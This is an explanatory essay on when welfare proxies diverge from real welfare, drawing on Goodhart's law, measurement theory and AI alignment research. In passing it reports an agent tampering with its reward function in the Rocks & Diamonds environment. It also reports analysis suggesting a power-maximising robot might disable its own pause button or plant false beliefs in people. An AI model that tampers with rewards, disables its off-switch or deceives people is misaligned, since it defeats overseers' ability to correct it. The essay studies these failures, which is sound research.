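# Predicting When Formal Measures of Human Welfare Will Diverge from the Good They Stand For

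## Welfare proxies and how they fail

A welfare proxy is a number that stands in for how well people's lives are going. Examples include national income per head, the average answer to a survey question about life satisfaction, and the approval ratings that users give an AI assistant. Governments, researchers and AI developers rely on such numbers because nobody can observe welfare directly, and they usually try to raise them. The question is whether anyone can predict when raising the number will stop making lives better.

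Suppose a government decides to run its social policy on reported life satisfaction. Every year it asks a large sample of residents how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and it moves money towards whichever programmes raise the average most. What the government cares about is the underlying good, G: how well residents' lives go. What it computes is the proxy, M: the average answer. The gap, ξ = M − G, is the difference between the two in a given state of the country or for a given programme. (Subtracting one from the other assumes that both sit on the same scale, which is already an idealisation.)

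Debt relief might raise the average from 6 to 7 because people worry less and sleep better, in which case G rises along with M. A letter to every household just before the survey, describing how much worse things are across the border, might raise M by the same amount without changing G. The survey results alone can't distinguish the two cases.

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the government selects its options for a high score. Searching through ten thousand combinations of programmes, question wordings and survey dates for the top scorer applies much more pressure than choosing the better of two programmes, and is far more likely to turn up the letter. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on the theory behind AI alignment, argues more generally that an imperfect proxy does little damage until someone optimises it. Training an AI assistant to raise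 users' reported satisfaction creates the same problem with a much more powerful search, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, consider the problem especially critical for AI. Several steps lie between the good and the resulting behaviour, and a gap can open at any of them.

Philosophers disagree about what G consists of, and their answers fall into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure minus suffering, so only they think a person benefits from a pleasant stupor they never wanted and get nothing else from. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, so only they think a fan benefits when a distant club wins a match, as the fan wanted, even if the fan never hears the result. Only objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a person's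 life even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. A life-satisfaction answer matches none of these accounts exactly, so the same survey result can be close to G on one account and far from it on another. The mechanisms below work the same way whichever account is right, provided that there is some definite G, which is open to doubt.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly adopted monetary targets as a more manageable stand-in for their final objective, controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money stock that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure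 on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could have disturbed any monetary relationship, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. Goodhart points to two kinds of behaviour that could produce this pattern. People subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, which is the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy models that treat past behaviour as fixed. The authorities, having announced a target, also want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or tolerate manipulation that they can see. A ministry that has promised higher life satisfaction has the same motive to tolerate the letter to households.

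According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have been the first to identify the problem. Campbell's law says that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger their motive to falsify it, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the growth of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim treats this as partly a paraphrase of Campbell.

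Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship, which can fail without making anyone worse off, even though the central bank loses a useful instrument. Campbell adds that what is being measured also deteriorates, as when a school drills its pupils for a test and they score misleadingly well but learn less. He also treats the damage as a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence allows no degrees or exceptions, and taken literally it is too strong, since people do sometimes improve things by pursuing a crude target. None of the three versions gives a condition that would let the government in the example work out whether its own measure is about to fail.

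### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant get closer to such a condition by separating the ways the relationship between a measure and its goal can break. In their basic set-up, a regulator cannot act on G(s), the true value of a state s, and sees only the measure M(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only states where M(s) ≥ c. Raising c is a simple form of optimisation pressure.

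The mildest mechanism is regressional. If M equals G plus random noise, then whoever selects for high M selects partly for noise. The town at the top of the life-satisfaction table is partly the town whose residents happened to answer in a good week. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, with variances σ²(G) and σ²(ξ). Then the expected good, given a score of m, is

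E[G | M = m] = m × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(ξ)).

If the good G and the error in the measure M have equal variances, a programme that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better for people. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. G still rises with M, but more slowly, so choosing programmes by their scores brings less benefit than the scores suggest but does no harm. This effect may explain some of what Goodhart saw, because a central bank that picks the monetary measure with the steadiest record is partly picking past luck.

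Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes conditions outside the range where a proxy tracks welfare. Reported satisfaction might track welfare well among people who answer between 3 and 8, but badly in a population that tranquillisers have pushed up to 10. This can happen because the planner fitted too simple a model, whose errors were negligible over the observed range but grow large outside it. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, just as a wind gauge starts to read too low once the wind exceeds its limit. In the second case, even a perfect fit to past data gives no protection, because those data were collected before the boundary was crossed.

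Selection alone can produce both of those failures, but causal failure requires someone to intervene. The government might notice that people report higher satisfaction when the question comes before the ones about debt and illness, and move it to the front of the questionnaire. Reported satisfaction would then rise without any improvement in people's lives. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the simpler example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on the measure itself, on an intermediate link between the goal and the measure, and on a cause that the two share. They also point out that a planner who understands the system correctly can still run into problems, because acting on the system changes it. For example, building enough windmills in one place will alter the wind that made the place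 attractive.

In adversarial failure, the last kind, people pursuing their own goals cause the proxy to diverge from welfare. For example, regional officials whose budgets depend on the satisfaction score might drop the unhappiest households from the sample. This is the mechanism closest to Campbell's law. One form of it is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells a similar story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to total weight, it made lumps of steel. The factory still had an incentive to game the new measure, so the failure only changed form.

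Several mechanisms often operate at once, but *Embedded Agency* suggests that they tend to set in at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This rule of thumb has exceptions, since officials may cheat on even a modest target if their pay depends on it. If the order is roughly right, small trials are weak evidence of how a measure will perform under stronger optimisation. A pilot in two towns would reveal the noise in the survey and perhaps a causal mistake. It would reveal little about what happens at the top of the scale, and less about manipulation, because people who intend to game a measure have reason to wait until the trial is over.

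### Shortfall and harm

"Failure" has been covering two different outcomes. Optimising the proxy may yield less good than was attainable, which is a shortfall, or it may leave less good than there was at the start, which is harm. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, defines both precisely, under the names ideal and actual proxy loss. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state that maximises the proxy. Then

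shortfall = (highest feasible G) − G(s*), and harm = G(s₀) − G(s*), where the second is positive.

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and the good is their sum, G = x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, so G is about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the planner maximises happiness alone, then M = x. The planner ends with no beauty and happiness of about 4.25, so G is also about 4.25. This is about 2.4 below the best feasible G, wherever the planner began. Whether there is any harm depends on the starting point, and Neth considers two.

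How G changes along the way depends on how the planner proceeds. If the planner first uses spare resources to raise happiness, and starts trading away beauty only when they run out, G rises for a while and then falls. The breaking point is the level of pressure at which G starts to fall, after which raising the proxy further lowers G.

| Start (x, y) | G at start | Happiness at breaking point | G at breaking point | G at end | Change from start |
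|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Starting from (2, 2), the planner overshoots badly but still leaves people slightly better off. Starting from (3, 3), pushing the same proxy to the same end state leaves people much worse off, and the breaking point comes at a lower level of happiness. So a society that is already doing well on the things a narrow target neglects has more to lose from pursuing that target, and less room to pursue it before the losses begin.

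El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw the line differently in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They use "harmful" to mean that higher M goes with lower G among the top-scoring options. A planner in that situation has passed the breaking point but may still be better off than at the start, as the first row of the table shows.

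### What a prediction could deliver

A government that wants to predict how its life-satisfaction policy will turn out could be asking very different questions, and the answer to one may not help with another.

A government might want to know whether its proxy will fail. Regression alone guarantees some divergence for any inexact measure, so the more useful question is whether the proxy will cause harm or a large shortfall. On that question, general results tend to establish only that failure is possible. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy, one that drives G to its lowest possible value as optimisation grows without limit. Their example is a railway junction with four possible switch settings.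 The controlling agent agrees with its human designers about three of them but gives the fourth, a crash, the highest value. This result is a reason for caution about measures that agree with human judgement nearly everywhere, but it doesn't show whether the government's own measure is catastrophic.

A forecast could instead identify the direction of failure, or the part of the objective that will suffer. Wang and Huang (2026) argue from five axioms in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. If the same holds for ministries, and the survey reaches only adults, the government should look for trouble among children. Such a forecast is useful even without a date, because the government can start watching the neglected part now.

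The most valuable forecast would identify the point past which pushing a measure further reduces welfare, so that the government could stop there. This is also the hardest forecast to make, because even in Neth's two-feature example that point depends on the starting state, and a cautious estimate can mean stopping too early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of systems that learn by maximising a reward, derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Because the rule has to be safe for every true objective the proxy might stand for, it can halt the process while the actual objective is still improving.

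Researchers disagree about which of these forecasts anyone can make, and from what information. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, base theirs on what the proxy omits, because an optimiser with limited resources will divert them from every feature that doesn't raise its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the real good, and find that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large amounts of real good. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use a modest set of repeated human ratings to estimate how much people will gain from a given small amount of optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes the sceptical position that nobody can locate the point where a proxy fails before reaching it.

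## Dividing a welfare objective into layers

Suppose the government's life-satisfaction score rises for five years while people's lives get no better. Satisfaction may have been the wrong idea of welfare from the start. If the idea was sound, the wording of the question may encourage polite answers, the survey may miss people with no fixed address, or the software that chooses programmes may have inferred a false pattern from sound survey data. A larger sample won't correct a badly worded question, and a better question won't help if the software is at fault. Dividing the objective into layers helps locate where the divergence begins. Each layer is a step from the underlying good to the number optimised and the behaviour that results.

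Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a case where the remedy depends on the answer. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. After several months, engineers found that the tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the objective it had written down rewarded similarity to past hires, and the tool met that objective well. More data of the same kind, or a more powerful model, would only have copied the old hiring pattern more exactly.

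### How the existing schemes line up

There is no standard list of layers. Social scientists have the most detailed account of the upper ones, because they have spent more than fifty years measuring things that can't be observed directly, such as democracy and ideology. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adapts a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which also specifies what observable things to count. The instrument is the procedure for counting them, such as a questionnaire, scoring rule or set of instructions for annotators. The measurements are the numbers it produces.

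Their example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every notion of demeaning. To systematise it, a researcher might pick three groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. The researcher then builds an instrument by choosing annotators (sociolinguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers) and writing their guidelines. If the patterns leave out common slurs, the count will miss them however carefully the annotators work, because the fault is in the definition.

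Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument, partly so that policymakers and affected groups can help debate the definition without technical training. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from background concept to instrument. A company makes this jump when it adopts thumbs-up ratings as its measure of how much an assistant benefits people. If the ratings later mislead the company, it has no written definition to check them against.

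In September 2018, the first post on DeepMind's safety blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Under specification, they distinguish three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer writes down. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Rudner and Toner show that the distinction also applies to human organisations. In their example, a company's leaders want employees to understand a topic better, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session, which employees attend but mostly ignore.

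Researchers who measure well-being ask about construct validity, or how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. In her work on the science of well-being, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova treats this as what makes a proxy good, since a measure has to relate closely to well-being even though nobody can observe well-being directly. Validity often conflicts with convenience. Household income, for example, is easy to record but often fails to translate into satisfaction with life. Validity also depends on which concept the researcher has in mind. A questionnaire might capture life satisfaction almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of welfare, if welfare consists of something else. Testing the questionnaire against life satisfaction therefore checks only the instrument, and researchers would have to test it against welfare to check the definition too.

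The table shows roughly how these schemes correspond.

| Layer | Social-science measurement | DeepMind's specifications | Well-being science | Life-satisfaction policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good as intended | Background concept | Ideal specification | Well-being | How well residents' lives go |
| Explicit definition | Systematised concept | – | Construct | Satisfaction with one's life as a whole |
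| Rule that yields a number | Instrument | Design specification | Questionnaire or index | A 0-to-10 question put to a sample |
| The number | Measurement | – | Score | This year's average |
| Resulting behaviour | – | Revealed specification | – | The programmes that receive money |

Social-science measurement ends with the number, so it leaves blank the layer for what an optimiser does with that number. DeepMind's scheme extends to behaviour but merges the definition with the instrument, so a designer can't tell a wrong concept from a bad questionnaire. A welfare proxy that someone will optimise needs all five layers.

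Even the top row is not quite G. A background concept is what people mean by a word. An ideal specification is what a designer wants, and the designer can get exactly that while everyone else is worse off. Rudner and Toner therefore call a match between ideal and revealed specification necessary but not sufficient, since the designer may be malicious or indifferent to harm. Swanson (2026), in *Corrigible Goodness Under Constraint*, allows for this by separating the good that an institution declares from the real good of the people it governs. Two more items lie between them: the files, categories and scores the institution uses to handle cases, and the particular target it encodes. A benefits office that declares support for people in need may in practice track who has the right documents.

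The most recent of these schemes, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sorts research rather than objectives. It separates specifying and validating the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Within specification, it distinguishes settings with a single stakeholder from those where several have competing preferences. That distinction matters for welfare because any average over residents fixes how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, and a government can adopt an average without anyone defending that weighting.

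### Errors below the written objective

Writing down an objective does not produce a system that satisfies it. Suppose the ministry trains a model to choose programmes, and let L be the model's loss on the written objective across all the cases it will meet in use, so that a lower L is better. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory to split the distance between the trained model and the best possible one:

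L(trained) − L(best possible) = [L(trained) − L(best on data)] + [L(best on data) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(best possible)].

The first bracket is optimisation error, which arises because training stops before it finds the rule that best fits the examples. The middle bracket is estimation error, which arises because the model fits a finite and often biased set of examples. The last bracket is approximation error, which arises because a model of a given size and design can't represent every rule, so even the best rule it can represent may fall short.

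Suppose the best possible rule has a loss of 0.10, the best rule in the class 0.14, the rule that fits the data best 0.19, and the trained model 0.21. The trained model's excess loss is then 0.11, of which approximation contributes 0.04, estimation 0.05 and optimisation 0.02. Estimation contributes the most, so the ministry would gain most from better data.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* states that none of the three terms can be negative. This is true of approximation and estimation error, but optimisation error can be negative because the rule that best fits the examples may not perform best in the world. If the ministry stopped training early and got a loss of 0.17, its optimisation error would be −0.02, and stopping early would have helped.

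Unlike the other two, estimation error also changes the objective that the model in effect learns. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them and fails when the background is unusual. Similarly, if contented households in the training data mostly had gardens, a welfare model might fund gardens. The decomposition also assumes that the world doesn't change while the model learns, but a recommendation system changes what its users like, and so changes the data its makers will use to train the next version.

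All three errors are measured from the written objective, not from G. If that objective misses something important, a model with almost no error can still produce an arbitrarily large shortfall. Reducing error in the lower layers can even increase the damage, since a system that pursues a bad objective poorly may do less harm than one that pursues it well. Some designers therefore leave optimisation error in place deliberately.

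### A worked case: maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that is unusually easy to divide into layers, because they write out every step and give reasons for it. They want an AI agent, which they call a robot, to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The robot neither knows nor guesses which goals people have, since Heitzig and Potham regard preferences as changeable and impossible to identify reliably. They consider power essential for well-being. That belief is the top layer of their objective, and a hedonist could object to it because someone with many options may be miserable.

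The next layer defines what it is to achieve a goal. A goal g is an event, such as getting to the other side of a door. For a person in state s, its value is

v(s, g) = E[r + γ × v(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state, r is 1 if the event happens there and 0 otherwise, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Apart from the discount, v is the probability that the event happens when the person is aiming for it. Heitzig and Potham choose this form because it keeps every value between 0 and 1 for everyone, so nobody can become a "utility monster" whose enormous satisfactions outweigh all other claims.

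To estimate v, the robot models people as acting partly from habit, making mistakes, and expecting the worst from any action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose that last assumption for the incentive it creates rather than for its realism. It lets the robot raise its score by labelling its buttons or promising to respond to a command in a certain way. They gave up some accuracy in the measure to get better behaviour from the robot, which a social scientist validating an instrument would not normally do.

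Power can already rise here without welfare rising, because a goal counts the same whether or not achieving it would be good for the person. For example, having the means to harm oneself adds to a person's power, and the robot would supply those means if it judged the person rational enough that they would most probably not use them. Heitzig and Potham also find that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make them less successful. Neighbours who wrongly trust each other may get more done, but anyone who counts knowledge as part of a good life will think those neighbours have lost something.

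One person's power combines these chances over all possible goals:

X = Σ v(s, g)^ζ, and W = log₂ X.

The logarithm expresses power in bits, so someone who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that the robot prefers reliable options. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use in their experiment, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits.

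This layer has a less obvious flaw in how it sets the number of options the robot offers. People make more mistakes when choosing from a longer list, so the robot limits the list's length. Heitzig and Potham derive a best menu size of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. Under their model of choice, a person picks correctly 83 per cent of the time from 5 options, for a power of 1.8 bits, but only 53 per cent of the time from 19, for a power of 2.4 bits. The longer menu serves people better if their wants are spread evenly over all 19 options. But if nearly everyone wants one of the same five, the longer menu makes them much more likely to end up with something else, even though their measured power rises by a third. The score is the same in both cases because the robot has no beliefs about what people want.

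To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η,

where the sum now runs over everyone and η is slightly above 1. (They include a parameter for inequality aversion and set it to 1, which gives this simpler form.) U is always negative, and it gets closer to zero as people gain power. Since 1/X falls quickly at first and then slowly, a gain for a powerless person counts for more than the same gain for a powerful one. They chose the strength of this effect to protect a person's last binary choice. If two people have one bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's only choice raises that person's term to 1, and no gain for the other can bring the total back down to where it was.

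This protection can fail in a larger group. A person who loses their last choice adds 1/2 to the sum, but three others who each go from one bit to two subtract a total of 3/4, so the sum falls and the robot's score rises. Whether this is a gain in welfare depends on how bad it is to have no choices at all, which the formula doesn't address. If the population can vary, a world in which fewer people are ever born also scores higher, other things equal, because every person adds a positive amount to the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics might arise, as they do for other approaches. They also acknowledge that a robot doing research for people might understand more of its findings than they do, and so gain more power than it gives them.

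The total adds up expected aggregate power over time:

V = E[Σ γᵗ × U(sₜ)],

with γ = 0.99 per time step in the experiment. Summing over time stops the robot from spending people's future power on a moment of great freedom now, and setting η above 1 discourages it from trading one period off heavily against another. The discount still limits how far ahead it looks: at 0.99, power a hundred steps away counts for 37 per cent of power now, and power five hundred steps away for less than 1 per cent. A further difficulty concerns commitment. An irreversible action ends the person's ability to choose it later, so the robot has a reason to delay and ask for confirmation. In one small model, where people err 10 per cent of the time, it asks twice before it obeys. That seems sensible for deleting files. But marrying, emigrating and having a child also close off options, and many people count such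 things among the best in their lives.

The robot then maximises V only softly, giving better actions a higher probability instead of always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this partly to guard against the effects of leaving aspects of power out of their metric, and they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted features.

In five training runs in a small simulated grid, a robot with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way of the person behind it, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging for the layers that concern a single person, but it provides no evidence about the aggregation formula because there was only one person in the grid.

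Errors in lower layers can also affect the behaviour. The analysis suggests that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button would generally enable only the pause button, and might disable even that if it judged itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham worry separately that training could favour world models that are convenient but wrong. A robot that overestimated its usefulness for this reason would disable the pause button just when people needed it.

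### How errors accumulate

Each step in a chain like this can look reasonable even when the first measure is a useless guide to the last. Manheim warns against assuming that correlation carries through an intermediate measure, and gives basketball as an example. Taller people and well-coordinated people both play better, but taller people tend to be less well coordinated.

A standard bound shows how bad this can get. If G correlates at a with some middle layer, and that layer correlates at b with the proxy M, then

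corr(G, M) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For a = b = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. Two links that most social scientists would consider strong are therefore compatible with no relationship between the ends. For example, suppose an index of living conditions is the sum of health and comfort, two unrelated quantities with equal variance. If welfare depended only on health and the survey measured only comfort, each would correlate with the index at about 0.7, but the survey would contain no information about welfare.

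The bound is a worst case. If the errors at the two steps are unrelated, the correlation between the ends is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and if the errors offset each other, it can be as high as 1. A positive correlation is certain only when a² + b² is greater than 1. Longer chains need much stronger links to guarantee one. Five layers have four links, and even if every link is 0.9, the correlation between the ends can be as low as −0.23, although unrelated errors would give 0.66.

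Fixing a faulty layer can make a measure less accurate, because errors in different layers can offset each other. When every layer is on one scale, the total gap ξ = M − G is the sum of the gaps at each step. Suppose politeness raises the average answer by half a point, while a sample with too many unhappy people lowers it by half a point. The published average is then correct, and a statistician who fixes only the sample will make it half a point too high. To know whether a repair will help, someone has to compare M with G directly as well as check each layer.

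### Moving a later layer without the earlier one

These correlations describe a system in which nobody is intervening. The effect of an intervention depends on which layer causes which. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes the simplest arrangement, in which an intervention changes the target and the target changes the measure. For example, if people's lives improve, they report higher satisfaction. But every layer also has causes other than the layer before it, and an intervention that acts through those causes will change the later layer without changing the earlier one.

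*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, a post that builds on DeepMind's scheme, gives an example from a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds. The agent is meant to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can also tamper with the reward function so that rocks earn reward too, which raises its reward without delivering more diamonds. Human examples often involve record-keeping. Blue zones are regions reported to have unusually many very old people, which admirers attributed to diet and exercise. Mateusz cites more recent evidence that many of the reported ages came from poor records, which left room for fraud. A government that copied the diet to match those figures would be acting on the wrong cause.

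Manheim looks for the causal link in the other direction and warns against rewarding anything that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions, pupils will ask questions that disrupt the lesson. The two positions are compatible, since a measure is safe to optimize if it can be raised only through G, or if raising it by any means raises G. Most welfare proxies meet neither condition, so it is useful to list what else could move each layer.

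Mateusz classifies the mistakes a planner can make about such a chain. The planner may be wrong about its structure (what causes what), its functions (how much one thing changes another) or its randomness. Each kind of mistake can arise because the planner's model was wrong from the start, because the world changed before the planner acted, or because the planner's own action changed it. For forecasting, the reason for a mistake matters more than its kind, because careful study of past data can reveal a model that was always wrong but not a change that only the new policy will cause. Some mistakes do no damage, such as misjudging random noise that simply adds to the outcome, which doesn't change which policy is best.

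Mateusz claims that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding these causal relationships, so that someone who knew all the relevant facts could in principle work out the best intervention. This is close to true by definition and of little use for prediction, because the relevant facts include how officials and software will respond to a target that nobody has tried yet. It also attributes every failure to the planner's ignorance, but a minister may understand that regional offices are dropping unhappy households from the sample and lack the authority to stop them.

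### A layered check in practice

Few organisations have tested their proxies layer by layer and published the results. Meta, which owns Facebook, is an exception. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software developed there for comparing a quick or cheap measure with the slower outcome it replaces. At four successive levels, the software checks whether the cases with known outcomes represent the whole population, whether the proxy matches the outcome case by case, whether the two agree in aggregate, and whether their relationship holds from one setting to another. These levels divide the lower part of the chain, from instrument to number, more finely than the schemes above, and each has its own corrections.

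The clearest evidence for working in this order comes from an attempt to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts and judged 31.9 per cent of those reviewed to be scams. But most of the reviewed accounts came from a queue that had already attracted suspicion. After Darmon and colleagues reweighted them to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0 per cent. On the reweighted data, the three candidate proxies detected only 17, 32 and 30 per cent of scams, and the team rejected all of them.

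A popular statistical correction, prediction-powered inference, would not have prevented the mistake. It takes the proxy's estimate for the whole population and adds the difference between the true and proxy figures in the reviewed sample. It lowered one proxy's estimate from 13.9 to 10.7 per cent, still about three and a half times the reweighted figure of 3.0 per cent, because the method requires a representative sample and this one was not. Darmon and colleagues also prove that applying the correction to a proxy that doesn't need it makes the estimates less accurate. The reweighted figure is also uncertain, because the reviewed accounts were too concentrated in one part of the population for reweighting to correct fully.

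In another case, a proxy failed for individuals but was still useful for judging experiments. Meta's financial-risk team had to wait more than 60 days to learn whether customers would pay, so it tried a model that predicted the result immediately. The model's predictions for individual customers were too noisy. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects tracked the real ones well (R² = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and matched their direction in 23. The team now uses the model in about 300 experiments a year to judge whether a change helps or hurts, but not by how much.

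Darmon and colleagues describe six applications in all. Meta adopted a proxy in four of them, once after a correction, and rejected every candidate in the other two. One rejection stopped the company from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes. Meta was reporting on its own tool and altered the figures slightly for confidentiality, though it says their relative sizes are intact.

The limits matter more for welfare. The software compares one proxy with one outcome and establishes statistical agreement, not causation. It needs past cases in which both are known, and its test of stability across settings is unreliable with fewer than five settings. Most importantly, it treats outcomes such as revenue, purchases and expert labels as the truth. It can certify that a quick measure predicts revenue, but not that revenue has anything to do with how well users' lives go, which is a question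 about layers it doesn't cover.

The checks also don't reproduce the conditions of use. The 22 experiments took place before anyone used the payment model to make decisions. Once teams keep the changes that score well on the model, they also start selecting for its errors, and the agreement found earlier may weaken. Meta periodically reruns the checks for its established applications, which can detect such a decline after it has begun.

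### From the place of failure to the pressure

Dividing an objective into layers helps predict which faults it will produce, but not how hard a robot or government would have to optimise before those faults outweighed the benefits. From the formulas of the human-power objective alone, a reader could predict that the robot would offer overlong menus, be reluctant to let people make binding choices, and sacrifice one person's last option if the group were large enough. A government could likewise predict the faults of its survey before asking anyone a question.

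*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* comes closest to connecting the two. It adds two layers to DeepMind's three: the best objective that the designer's chosen formalism can express, which comes just before the written objective, and the executable code, which comes just after it. It then assigns a mechanism to most of the gaps between layers. The limits of the formalism produce regressional failure, a poor choice of objective within it produces extremal failure, and flaws in the code produce causal failure. The last gap, between code and behaviour, contains robustness problems. Since *Embedded Agency* suggests that the mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, one might hope to use the mapping to predict the order in which the layers will fail.

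This hope is slim. According to the post itself, it is unclear where regressional failure ends and extremal failure begins, because a badly chosen formalism can also be wrong in systematic ways. The post also notes that an adversary can exploit a gap almost anywhere. Even knowing the order in which layers fail would not tell us the point at which each one fails. In Neth's example, the breaking point moved with the starting state, although the faulty layer stayed the same. *Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that nobody can locate this point in advance, because nobody can express G in mathematical terms. Doing better requires knowing more about the faulty layer than its position, starting with what it leaves out.

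## The view that omitted features predict failure

Anyone can find out what a measure leaves out by reading its formula or questionnaire. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, knowing this is enough to predict where an optimiser will end up, whatever route it takes. Predicting whether people will be worse off there also requires some knowledge of the good, and most of the argument over this view is about how much knowledge is needed.

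### The model

A state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness, health and beauty, and G rises with every one of them. A cost function C, which also rises with every feature, represents the limit on resources. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no feature is below its floor, the lowest level it can reach. The proxy M counts only some of the features and rises with each one it counts. Neth calls this a subset proxy. An optimiser moves the world through feasible states until M is as high as it can go.

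Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that ranks posts for the users of a website. G is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the features' squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers count only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises these two, G rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with any other pair of features.

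If no feature can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of k features makes those k equal, sets the others to zero and ends with G = 10√k. G is then 10 for one feature, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three, compared with 20 in the best feasible state, where all four features equal 5. A website that starts with G = 18 therefore ends up worse off even if the measure counts three of the four features.

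### Why omitted features fall to their floors

When M is at its maximum, every omitted feature must be at its floor. Suppose one of them, say beauty, were still above its floor. Lowering beauty slightly would free some resources without changing M, because M doesn't count beauty. Using those resources for a little more of something M does count would raise M and still be feasible, so M could not have been at its maximum. The same reasoning applies to every other omitted feature.

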